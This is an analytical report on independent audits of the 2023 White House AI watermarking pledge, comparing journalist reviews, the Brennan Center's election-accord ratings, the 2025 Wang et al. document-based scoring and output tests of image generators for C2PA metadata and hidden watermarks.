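# Independent audits of the July 2023 White House watermarking pledges

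## What the companies promised and how it can be checked

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their systems. In the fifth, the watermarking pledge, they promised to mark pictures, video and sound when their systems generate them, and to build tools for recognising this content afterwards. Nine more companies signed over the next twelve months, bringing the total to 16. The White House assigned no one to check whether the companies kept the promise. Journalists and academics checked instead, chiefly MIT Technology Review in July 2024 and, a year later, Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

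### How marking works and how it fails

A watermark is part of the content itself. Some are visible, like a logo in the corner of a picture, which anyone can crop out. To add a hidden one, the generator shifts the brightness of many pixels, or the shape of a sound wave, by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that matching software can find later. Google's SynthID works this way. A hidden watermark usually survives light editing, but heavy compression, added noise or a pass through a second AI model can damage it too much for the software to find it. An attacker may also manage to forge a watermark by copying it onto a genuine photograph.

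Provenance metadata is information attached to a file, such as which software made it, when, and what edits followed. The main standard, C2PA, is named after the group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists work on C2PA next to SynthID, and a company can use both. Software that follows C2PA signs the record cryptographically so that later tampering shows, and users see the result as "Content Credentials". The signature does not prevent someone from removing the record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites discard metadata when someone uploads a picture, so people remove it every day without meaning to.

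A detector is a tool for checking whether a particular company's system made a piece of content. It may be a public web page or an API, which lets other software send queries. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, mentions one example, a research demo that helps people judge whether an image came from Meta AI. A detector that looks for a watermark fails when the watermark fails. One that looks for telltale traces in unmarked content will sometimes flag content the system didn't make and miss content it did. A negative result from one company's detector does not rule out that another company's system made the content.

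### The text of the pledge

The original wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It contains four undertakings, which are also the four indicators that Wang and colleagues later scored:

1. The companies will develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems", for audio that their publicly available systems create.
2. They will do the same for visual content.
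3. They will develop tools or APIs to determine whether their own system created a particular piece of content.
4. They will work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a technical framework that helps users tell people's audio and pictures from AI's.

The mark should identify the service or model that made the content. It need not identify the user.

The "and/or" in the pledge lets a company use C2PA metadata alone, without watermarking the pixels. The pledge also doesn't define "robust", so it is unclear whether metadata alone qualifies. Someone worried about deception would probably take "robust" to mean that the mark survives ordinary handling, including an upload to a social network, which metadata often doesn't. A company could answer that its metadata is robust because nobody can alter the signed record undetected.

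The detector clause has a similar gap. It only requires the companies to develop a detector, although the pledge's heading is about enabling "users" to understand what they are looking at, which suggests a tool open to the public. A company with a detector that only its staff can use has arguably met the letter of the clause, though it is hard to see how that helps any user.

The pledge excludes two kinds of audio and visual content. The first is content that people can readily distinguish from reality, which presumably includes much cartoon and fantasy imagery, so an unmarked cartoon is not necessarily a breach. The second is content designed to be recognisable as the product of a company's AI, and the White House gave the default voices of AI assistants as an example.

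The commitment also leaves out text. Its heading limits it to sound and pictures, and nearly every sentence repeats that limit, so a company whose models only write text had nothing to mark under it. Readers of the White House's publicity could easily have thought text was covered, because its fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promised mechanisms "to ensure that users know when content is AI-generated" without mentioning the limit.

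### Which systems and which companies

The marking clauses apply to systems "within scope introduced after the watermarking system is developed". Products already on the market in July 2023 could therefore stay unmarked. The clauses cover new products only if they are released after the company has finished a watermarking system, and the pledge sets no date for finishing one. Read literally, the pledge lets a company release unmarked image generators while it works on its watermark, even if that takes years.

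The phrase "within scope" limits the pledge further, and its meaning changed between the first two rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first version in July 2023. Where its commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as that frontier. Under this wording, a signatory could release an image generator weaker than DALL-E 2 without having to mark its output. There was no benchmark for audio, because none of the five named models is a sound generator.

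Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for that round, left the watermarking pledge unchanged but defined its scope relative to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment" instead of the industry frontier. That makes sense for companies that were behind the leaders and might never have released anything covered by the July wording. It also lets a company leave out a smaller, cheaper image model that is less capable than its best. The September text contains nothing on whether the new scope also applies to the July signatories. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

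How strictly an auditor should apply the scope wording is debatable. The pledge uses the word "systems" while the scope sentence uses "models", and "overall more powerful" is a strange test for comparing a voice generator with a chatbot. To apply the test strictly, an auditor would first have to rank every model by overall power, and neither text includes a method for doing so. But an auditor who ignored the scope wording might fault companies for not marking products they never promised to mark.

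### No referee, and an open end

The pledge had no monitoring body, deadline or penalty. The White House said the companies were making the commitments "immediately" but gave no date for fulfilling them. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, acknowledged in an interview that the agreements had no defined recourse if a company fell short, as KSL reported in *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. He promised that the government would use "every lever" it had. Two years later, Wang and colleagues concluded that there had never been a mechanism for monitoring implementation or informing the public about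 it.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". As of December 2026, such regulations exist in at least two places.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. This requirement has applied to newly released systems since 2 August 2026, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gave providers of older systems until 2 December. Companies that break the Act's transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to *Safer and more transparent AI* (European Commission, 2026).

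California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day in August, as Morgan Lewis noted in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), and the state widened it on 30 September. The current version, described in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), requires providers to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio as far as is technically feasible, name themselves and their system in the mark, and offer a free tool for recognising their own output. These requirements closely match the clauses of the 2023 pledge, but the law replaces "robust" with a requirement that the mark be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Washington State has also passed a provenance law, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), but it does not take effect until 1 February 2027.

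On a natural reading, laws have replaced the pledge in the EU and California. Elsewhere its status is unclear, because the companies never specified whose regulations would replace it. This does not affect the main audits, which judged what companies had done by the end of 2024, before either law's marking duties applied.

### Was it the measurable promise?

Some observers thought in 2023 that this commitment would be easy to judge. In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, a letter to readers of his education company DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng (2023) wrote that most of the eight points were so vague that the companies could declare success without doing much new. He called the watermarking commitment "concrete and actionable" and proposed using it to test the government's soft approach to regulation. He expected resistance because a watermark can drive users away,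 and he welcomed a joint promise because it eased the competitive pressure to leave content unmarked. He suggested checking after three or six months which companies had built a robust system, which had built a weak one that users could get around (by paying a fee, for example), and which had built nothing.

Ng was right that the core of the watermarking pledge can be checked, because outsiders can see whether a file carries a mark and whether a detector exists. They can also see whether a company has a bug bounty or has published a report on a new model, both of which other commitments promised. The watermarking pledge is still more concrete than a promise to "prioritize research on societal risks".

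The pledge's wording supports Ng's test less well. He chose the period of three or six months himself, and the pledge set no deadline, so a company with nothing to show in January 2024 had not missed one. He distinguished robust systems from weak ones, but the pledge does not define "robust". His main example was a company that uses a language model to write marketing copy and does not want readers to know, but the pledge does not cover text. Ng also thought watermarking would be very difficult to enforce in open-source systems, where users can modify the software to turn the watermark off. The pledge makes no exception for such systems, even though Meta and Stability AI had both released models openly by then. Before measuring compliance, each auditor has therefore had to decide alone what counts as robust, which products are covered and by when a company should have acted.

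### Three ways to check

The simplest method is for a journalist to ask each company about the pledge and publish the replies, as MIT Technology Review did. This can uncover work that no public document describes, such as an internal detector or a watermark still being tested. But it establishes little beyond what a company is willing to say on the record, because the company chooses which facts to mention. A company asked about marking its images, for example, can reply that it has joined a standards group.

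Wang and colleagues' approach of reading the companies' public documents is easier to repeat and to dispute, because anyone can open the same page and argue about whether it supports the point. The auditor can also apply the same questions to all 16 signatories. However, the absence of a document is hard to interpret. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company may keep its watermarking promise and leave no public trace of it. A published document is evidence that the company described a practice, but it does not establish that every product follows it.

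The third method is an output test, in which outsiders generate a picture or a sound clip, inspect the file for metadata and submit it to the company's detector if there is one. They can then repeat these checks after cropping, compressing or uploading the file. Of the three methods, only this one bears directly on whether the marking is "robust". The results apply only to the product and subscription plan tested, as they were on that date, and the company may change the product or plan a week later. A tester who finds no metadata and has no access to a detector cannot tell an unmarked picture from one with a hidden watermark that only the company can read. A company that keeps its detector private can therefore prevent an output test from showing that it failed to watermark its images.

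## The July 2024 reviews, which asked the companies

For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep them. She reported the results in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). Six companies replied and Inflection declined to comment. Heikkilä had the replies read by outside experts, including Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who later co-wrote the 2025 study. She then gave each of the eight commitments a short verbal grade.

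She graded the commitments rather than the companies, so a grade can hide large differences between signatories. She also questioned only the first seven signatories, leaving out the eight that joined in September 2023, even though these included Adobe and Stability AI, whose business is largely image generation.

### What the six companies reported

Google had SynthID. Meta had developed Stable Signature to watermark images and AudioSeal to watermark speech. Amazon was adding an invisible watermark to pictures from its Titan image generator. OpenAI had put a watermark into Voice Engine, its custom voice model, and had built a classifier to recognise images from DALL-E 3. Microsoft and OpenAI were also attaching C2PA metadata to generated images. Anthropic had no watermarking tool, but its model didn't make images.

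That is a fair amount of work for one year, but some of it counts for less under the pledge than it seems to. The audio clause covers publicly available systems, and Voice Engine was still a research preview in January 2025, as OpenAI told the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University. Most people therefore couldn't use the product that carried the watermark. OpenAI also shared its classifier with research labs and journalism nonprofits but did not offer it to everyone. Whether that satisfies the detector clause depends on who the detector is meant for, which the pledge leaves unclear.

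Meta released Stable Signature and AudioSeal for other developers to use, but publishing a watermarking method doesn't show that a company applies it to its own products. Better evidence about Meta's products comes from February 2024, when the company said it would put visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata on images from its AI tools. MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech's watermarking plans are some welcome good news* covered the announcement.

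### Why the grade was "Good"

Heikkilä graded the watermarking commitment "Good", even though she called watermarking experimental and unreliable in the same assessment. This is odd if the grade measures compliance, because the companies had promised "robust" mechanisms, and an unreliable mechanism doesn't seem robust.

Heikkilä's February article suggests that she was grading the companies on progress. In it, she described the new marking plans as "much better than the status quo, which is next to nothing". She also wrote that she was generally sceptical of voluntary rules, because they have no real accountability mechanism and companies can change them whenever they want. Someone who starts from that baseline can reasonably call a year of new watermarks and growing support for C2PA good. If so, the grade is not a finding that the seven companies had kept the promise.

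Hickok's view of the commitments as a whole was much less favourable. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, she saw "some good practices towards their own products" but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on good governance and the protection of rights. The two judgements are compatible because watermarking applies to a company's own products, and it is among the easier practices to adopt since it changes little about how the company builds or sells its models.

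The White House was more positive. Its spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, thanked the companies for their progress and said the president was still calling on Congress to pass bipartisan AI legislation. She did not dispute any company's account of its work.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Bommasani told Heikkilä that it was unclear what the commitments had changed, because the companies might have taken the same measures without them. A list of tools built after July 2023 can't show which ones the companies would have built anyway.

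Some of the work began before the July 2023 pledges, which partly described what the most active companies were already doing. Adobe co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes provenance metadata, in 2019. Microsoft was a founding member of C2PA.

The timing of the newer work does not show whether the pledges prompted it. Meta, Google and OpenAI all announced marking measures in early February 2024, about seven months after signing. Shortly before that, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift had caused a scandal, and voters had received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden told them to stay home. 2024 was also a major election year, and the EU was close to adopting its AI Act. Any of these could have prompted the announcements.

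TikTok and ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, did similar work without signing the White House pledge. TikTok began attaching Content Credentials to content in 2024, and ElevenLabs released a classifier that recognises speech made with its own system. They are a weak comparison with the signatories, however, because both signed a separate accord on election deepfakes in February 2024, and the White House pledge may have helped make marking AI-generated content an industry norm that they then followed.

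In the pledge's favor, Google joined C2PA's steering committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May and Meta in September. These moves match the promise to work with industry peers and standards bodies, and they fit Andrew Ng's point about competitive pressure. The pledge was probably one of several pressures on the companies, and nobody has shown how much it contributed.

### Does a watermark solve the problem?

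Bommasani also asked whether technical fixes make real progress on the social concerns behind the pledge. People want to know whether a picture is synthetic because they don't want to be deceived. A company can mark every image it generates without reducing deception much, because someone making a deepfake can use another company's generator or strip the mark, and viewers may never see a label.

The best counterargument is that marking can help without being foolproof. Henry Ajder, a generative AI expert whom Heikkilä quoted in February, said the aim was to make it harder for people to create and share harmful content. Determined people will get past the obstacles, but others may give up. This is plausible for casual misuse but less convincing for a well-funded disinformation campaign, and marking works better if smaller developers do it too, as Heikkilä recommended. We can't test either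 argument with the companies' replies, which describe tools and contain no evidence about whether fewer people were deceived.

### The companies' own exam

Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at UC Berkeley, told Heikkilä that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", and she doubted that their checks on themselves were rigorous. She had made nearly the same point to Tech Brew (2023) in the week after the first companies signed. According to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation*, she still thought that the US should demand that companies follow through while it lacked a comprehensive federal law.

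The Brennan Center asked signatories to report on each White House commitment by number, and some of the replies it received between December 2024 and January 2025 illustrate her objection. For the watermarking pledge, Palantir described how its software tracks the origin and history of customers' data. This is "provenance" in one sense, but it has little to do with telling people that a picture is synthetic. Palantir added that it was still exploring and prototyping ways to detect AI content. Google described SynthID and its C2PA work, then listed its disclosure rules for election advertisers and YouTube creators under the same heading. Those rules may be useful, but they rely on other people to label content, not on marks that Google's models add to their output.

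Inflection wrote that it did not "yet have a formal watermarking system in place", and Google called its own tools "still nascent and case-specific". These admissions deserve more trust than the achievements the companies listed, because neither company had an obvious reason to understate its progress.

### A harsher review in the same month

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also appeared in July 2024. Its main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch. He found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but had often implemented them weakly.

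Stein-Perlman's clearest example was the promise to reward outsiders for reporting problems. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties, but these excluded important safety concerns such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought the promise was worded so vaguely that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a check the commitments explicitly mention. A Meta spokesperson answered that the company tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

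Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said the companies had "the trappings" of responsible development but not much follow-through. He complained that even when companies reported testing their models, outsiders did not know exactly what the companies had tested or what they had found.

The article doesn't discuss watermarks, so it neither supports nor contradicts Heikkilä's grade. But Stein-Perlman's reasoning about bug bounties also applies here. A company that attaches metadata to its images, knowing that most of it will disappear when people share them, is much like one whose bounty excludes jailbreaks. It has arguably done what it promised, but this has achieved less than the public would expect.

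### A second check, from the elections accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. Its first commitment overlaps heavily with the watermarking pledge, since it calls for tools such as watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers. Ten of the White House signatories joined the accord.

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated the companies on each commitment. It drew on their replies to a May 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, their updates for the accord's website that September, and their replies to the Center's own request in December. Only 12 of the 27 companies answered the December request. Adobe, Anthropic, IBM and Meta were among those that did not.

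The table shows the ten White House signatories' ratings on provenance technology, with the main work that the Brennan Center recorded for each.

| Company | What it reported | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Content Credentials on images from its Firefly generator | Met |
| Amazon | Hidden watermarks in images and video, C2PA metadata on some images | Met |
| Google | SynthID for images, audio, video and text | Met |
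| Meta | Visible and invisible marks on content from its models | Met |
| Microsoft | C2PA metadata in its most popular consumer image generators | Met |
| OpenAI | C2PA metadata on DALL-E 3 images and Sora videos, watermark in Voice Engine | Met |
| Stability AI | C2PA metadata on images and video made through its API | Partially met |
| Anthropic | Automated systems for detecting misuse | Partially met |
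| IBM | Joint work on standards for the provenance of data | Partially met |
| Inflection | Research into possible marking methods | Partially met |

The "met" ratings broadly agree with Heikkilä's findings but don't independently confirm them. The Brennan Center said openly that it accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, so both reviews could repeat the same exaggeration. The Brennan Center also used each company's best rating from the three rounds. Amazon, for example, got only "partially met" for describing the Titan watermark in its answer to Warner, but "met" for its later answer about newer models.

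The "partially met" rating is very broad. Stability AI received it despite having a working C2PA system that recorded the model's name and version in each file. The Center marked the company down partly because it had not addressed content made outside its API, a serious gap for a developer whose models people can download and run themselves. Inflection received the same rating with no marking system at all. The ratings are therefore hard to use for judging the White House pledge without the underlying answers.

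The Center blamed the accord for much of this. The companies had not agreed on metrics for reporting progress or given outside groups a chance to audit their claims. The White House pledge has the same two weaknesses.

### What a reply can establish

A specific reply is decent evidence that a tool exists, because a large company would be taking a needless risk if it named a product and described its watermark without having built anything. Outsiders can also test specific replies. Stability AI's description, for instance, implies that any image file generated through its API should contain a signed record.

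It is much harder to learn from the companies' answers how much of their output is marked. OpenAI wrote that it embeds metadata in "all images generated by DALL·E 3", but that claim covers only one model. Amazon said that images from Nova Canvas get both a watermark and C2PA metadata, but mentioned only the watermark for video from Nova Reel. None of the White House signatories that answered the Brennan Center reported what share of all its generated images or audio was marked, how often its detector made mistakes, or how many marks survived after users shared the files. A company could truthfully describe an excellent watermark on its newest model while most of its users were still generating unmarked images with an older one.

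Reviews that ask the companies also depend on their willingness to answer. After the presidential election in November 2024, FedScoop found that only a handful of companies would comment publicly on whether they were still following the White House commitments. A refusal to comment is not evidence that a company has stopped marking its output.

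## The 2025 study that scored 16 companies on their public documents

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published, without contacting them. Fourteen got the full score for the watermarking pledge, but more than half of the points for this pledge went to companies because they had nothing to mark.

### How the scoring worked

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a passage from the White House text. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, which made 480 scores. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. A zero could mean that the researchers found no evidence or too little.

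The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, transparency reports, technical papers, model cards and product policies. Then, for each pairing of company and indicator, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator. They read the documents it linked to and reviewed hundreds in total. They counted only material that a company had deliberately published itself, not press reports, leaks or outside analysis, and only what they had gathered by 31 December 2024.

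Two of the four authors scored every pair independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Two people giving points at random to about half the pairs would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues mainly blamed the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents. The figure covers all eight commitments, so it doesn't measure how often the two scorers disagreed about watermarking.

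The researchers also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so they did not fix all of them before seeing the evidence. This is hard to avoid with commitments this vague, but it means the documents being scored could have influenced the criteria.

### The watermarking scores

The study used one indicator for each of the pledge's four commitments, which covered audio, visual content, detectors and standards. The audio and visual indicators each required that a company "develops and implements" a marking system for content created by any of its publicly available models. The detector indicator required only that the company develop a tool, and the standards indicator required that it collaborate with others on a common framework.

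The table shows the scores and the main evidence that Wang and colleagues accepted.

| Company | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 4/4 | Its own material on its Content Authenticity tools |
| Amazon | 4/4 | Its documents on the Nova models, membership of C2PA's steering committee; audio point by default |
| Google | 4/4 | SynthID for the audio, visual and detector points; work with the Partnership on AI on synthetic media |
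| Meta | 4/4 | AudioSeal; visible labels on photorealistic AI images; a statement that it was building tools to identify markers; work on provenance standards |
| Microsoft | 4/4 | Watermark in its "personal voice" feature; provenance metadata; a public page for reading Content Credentials; co-founding C2PA |
| OpenAI | 4/4 | A statement about tamper-resistant watermarking; a classifier for DALL-E 3 images; membership of C2PA |
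| Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI | 4/4 each | None needed: all four points by default |
| Stability AI | 3/4 | Content Credentials in its API for the visual and detector points; work on adopting C2PA; nothing found on audio |
| Apple | 0/4 | An intention to label AI images in their metadata, without evidence that it had done so |

Fourteen companies scored four points each and Stability AI scored three, for a total of 59 out of a possible 64 points, or 92.2%. This was the highest average for any of the eight commitments. Public reporting came second at 64%, and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) came last at 17%.

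### Points for having nothing to mark

Wang and colleagues gave a company the watermarking points by default if its flagship model made no audio or images. Eight companies received all four points this way and Amazon received one for audio, so 33 of the 59 points were defaults.

The study itself describes many of the points as vacuous and gives a separate average of 83.9% for companies whose models make images or audio, or 26 of the 31 points that remain after removing the default points. This is still higher than the average for any other commitment, so watermarking would have come first even without the default points. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, accounts for four of the five missing points. Leaving it out as well would raise the result to 26 of 27, or 96.3%.

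A company that makes no pictures cannot break a promise to mark them, which is a good reason not to give it zero. But giving it full marks rewards it for not having a product, and produces some odd comparisons. Inflection, which told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system, scored 100%, while Stability AI, which had built signed metadata into its API, scored 75%.

The fourth default point, for the promise to work with industry peers on a technical framework, is the hardest to justify. That promise also applies to companies without an image generator, although the words "as appropriate" might excuse them. Several signatories without one could have contributed to standards, and the default point meant that nobody had to check whether they did.

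A simpler approach would be to exclude the inapplicable indicators from both the points earned and the points available. Wang and colleagues did not publish overall scores on this basis, but readers can calculate them from the study's figures. The overall average would fall from 53.3% (256 of 480 points) to 49.9% (223 of 447). Inflection would fall much further, from 36.7% (11 of 30) to 26.9% (7 of 26). Adobe also had 11 of 30 points, but it would stay at 36.7%, almost ten percentage points above Inflection, because none of its watermarking points were default points.

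The overall average is slightly uncertain because different versions of the study report different figures. Wang and colleagues first posted it on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. The average is 53% in the revised version's abstract, 54% in the conference paper and 52% in the abstract in the online proceedings. Palantir's score may explain part of the variation. One summary table in the revised version gives the company no points for protecting model weights, but the detailed evidence gives it three default points because it did not appear to develop frontier models. If the correct total is 251 points, or 52.3%, removing the watermarking defaults brings the average to 48.8%. Either way, removing them lowers the average by about three and a half points and leaves the watermarking total at 59.

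### Which products counted

For indicators about a particular model, the researchers said they would score the company's flagship, the model they judged most prominent or capable. They argued that the September 2023 commitments focus on leading models and that many companies build most of their AI products on such models. They acknowledged that the commitments might also cover other models.

The researchers did not apply this rule consistently when scoring watermarking. Nvidia's listed flagship, Nemotron-4 340B, generates text, so they gave Nvidia four default points without examining its other models. The listed flagships of OpenAI (o1), Meta (Llama 3.3) and Microsoft (Phi-4) also generate text, but the researchers scored these companies on other products, such as DALL-E 3 and Microsoft's voice feature.

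The inconsistency matters most for Apple and Stability AI, the two companies that lost points. Apple's listed flagship is a family of language models, so the rule that exempted Nvidia would also have exempted Apple. Amazon got its audio point by default because its flagship models make no audio. Stability AI should have got one for the same reason, since its flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, is an image generator. If Wang and colleagues had applied the flagship rule to every company, all 16 would have scored 100%.

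Looking beyond a company's flagship model is better, because the pledge covers systems that make audio and pictures, and the flagship may make neither. It would also have made the comparison between Apple and Nvidia fair. Nvidia's score would have depended on whether it had other models that made images or sound, and on whether it marked their output.

### What a company had to show

The criteria for the first two points refer to content from "any" of a company's publicly available models. In the pledge, "any" most naturally means every covered system, but the researchers seem to have read it as "at least one", since Microsoft earned its audio point with a watermark in a single voice feature. A company could therefore earn the point while leaving the rest of its audio unmarked.

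Both indicators have "robust" in their names, but their criteria include no test of robustness, such as whether a mark survives compression, cropping or an upload. Scoring was yes-or-no, so Microsoft's metadata and Google's pixel watermark earned the same visual point even though they differ in durability.

Some points are questionable even under the study's own criteria. For the audio point, a company had to develop and implement a marking system, but the evidence for Meta is only that it published AudioSeal, not that it used AudioSeal in its own products. OpenAI received its audio point for a statement about watermarking its audiovisual content. The criterion requires a publicly available model, but the audio watermark OpenAI described to the Brennan Center was in Voice Engine, which was still a research preview.

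The evidence behind the detector points also varies a good deal. Microsoft cited a web page where people can inspect the Content Credentials of an image made with DALL-E through its cloud service. Stability AI got the point for adding those credentials to its API, which also earned it the visual point. Both approaches fail if someone removes the metadata. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 classifier can work without metadata, but it was not available to everyone.

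Meta got the detector point for saying that it was building tools to identify markers at scale, while Apple got nothing for saying that it intended to label AI images. This can be defended on a literal reading of the criteria, since a company building a detector is "developing" one, while the criterion for marking also requires implementation. But the researchers were stricter with Meta on insider threats to its model weights, giving it zero because it had stated an intention without evidence of implementation. If they had applied that standard to the detector, Meta would probably have lost the point.

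Only a few points are in doubt, and watermarking would not be among the worst-kept promises even without them. But the companies received all of these points, so the 83.9% figure is more likely to be too high than too low as a measure of working marks and detectors. Undisclosed work could have lowered the score, particularly for Apple.

### The case for yes-or-no scores and public evidence

Wang and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They admit that binary scores are "potentially reductive" and can lose useful information. But they argue that narrow questions leave less room for personal judgement than a single grade for a whole commitment, and that a scorer only has to decide whether the evidence meets one threshold. They also published the evidence and reasoning behind each score so that others could apply different criteria.

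A reader who thinks that Meta's detector point was too generous can find the justification, remove the point and recalculate the total. This is an advantage over the verbal grades in the July 2024 review. But narrow questions reduce subjectivity only if the threshold for a point is clear, and no criterion specifies how much of its output a company must mark. Scoring each of the first two indicators on three levels (no marking, some marking, and marking across all relevant products) would have captured much of the missing detail, but the scorers would have needed far more information from the companies.

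The study also argues that it is fair to judge companies on their disclosures, even though most of the commitments required none, because the commitments were prominent and these companies have often endorsed transparency. Using only company documents also lets each company improve its score by publishing more.

That is a reasonable way to measure public accountability. Secrecy is also harder to defend for watermarking than for the protection of model weights, where disclosure might help a thief. A company can say that it marks its images without revealing how to remove the mark. But the method is one-sided as a measure of compliance. Because the researchers excluded outside evidence, a company that described its watermark well would keep its point even if an independent test found unmarked images or the watermark rarely worked.

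### How independent is it of the 2024 review?

Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. They clearly do on watermarking, where all seven companies she contacted scored 100%, although Anthropic and Inflection did so by default. The 2025 study adds nine companies, specific criteria and many more documents.

The agreement between the two audits is limited confirmation, mainly because both relied on what the companies said about themselves. The audits are also not fully separate, since Bommasani had advised Heikkilä in 2024, though there is no sign that this biased either audit.

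### Recommendations for future commitments

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies, and the problems with the watermarking scores illustrate all three.

The researchers first ask for commitments that precisely specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. For watermarking, this would mean defining "robust", for example by listing the kinds of editing a mark must survive, and saying whether every product must carry one. They could then have applied the government's criteria instead of writing their own.

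The study's second recommendation is to tailor commitments to particular companies or to their roles in the supply chain. The White House asked Palantir and Stability AI for the same watermarking promise, although only Stability AI had an image generator as its main product. Tailored commitments would remove the need for most default points. The study cites the 2024 White House commitments on sexual imagery made or shared without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

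Finally, the study recommends that companies let the public verify what they have done. It suggests that each company publish a transparency report six months after signing, listing its actions on each commitment and explaining what it changed because of its promise. The study praises Anthropic for a web page that matches its actions to its commitments, but notes that such a page does not prove compliance.

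Such a report would have helped answer Bommasani's question of whether the companies would have acted anyway. It would also have saved the researchers from searching hundreds of documents for evidence that a company could have put on one page. But the company would still be describing its own work. For the watermarking pledge, a more useful report would list which products mark their output, which do not, and where the public can find the detector, so that outsiders could check the list against the products.

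## Testing the companies' products

Both main audits relied on what the companies had said or published. In 2025 and 2026, several outsiders generated images and videos themselves and looked for the marks. They usually found marks on new files from the signatories' image generators, but cropping or uploading a file often made the marks undetectable. Some products, including Apple's, do not appear in any of these tests.

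### How an output test works

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each one for at least two pictures. One prompt was "A PhD student", and another asked for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They saved each picture with the product's own download button if it had one, because other ways of saving can lose metadata.

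They then read each file's metadata, submitted the file to C2PA's public verification tool and ran two watermark detectors. One came from Google, and the other was an open-source tool that reads the watermark used by Stability AI and another developer, Black Forest Labs. They also searched each product's documentation and any public code for mentions of marking.

To test whether a mark is robust, a tester also has to run the detector on cropped, compressed, screenshotted or uploaded copies of the same file, with the untouched original as a control. If the detector finds the mark in the original but not in the cropped copy, cropping has damaged the mark. If it finds no mark in either, the product may never have marked the file. The tester should include genuine photographs, since otherwise a detector that labelled every file "AI" would get a perfect score.

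### What testers found in new files

Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in images from 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. The signatories' own products did much better. The table lists every product in the sample that a signatory ran itself, plus two Stability AI models that the researchers used through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

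| Product | Company | Mark found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | C2PA |
| Bing Image Creator | Microsoft | C2PA |
| Firefly | Adobe | C2PA and a visible label |
| Gemini | Google | Hidden watermark and metadata |
| DreamStudio | Stability AI | Hidden watermark |
| Stable Diffusion XL, on Hugging Face | Stability AI | None |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, on Hugging Face | Stability AI | None |

The study's results are better evidence than a company's description of its own watermark, but they still rely partly on such descriptions, because the study counted a system as marked if the researchers detected a mark or if the provider's documentation described one. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that only the developer can read. Meta, Amazon and Apple were not in the sample.

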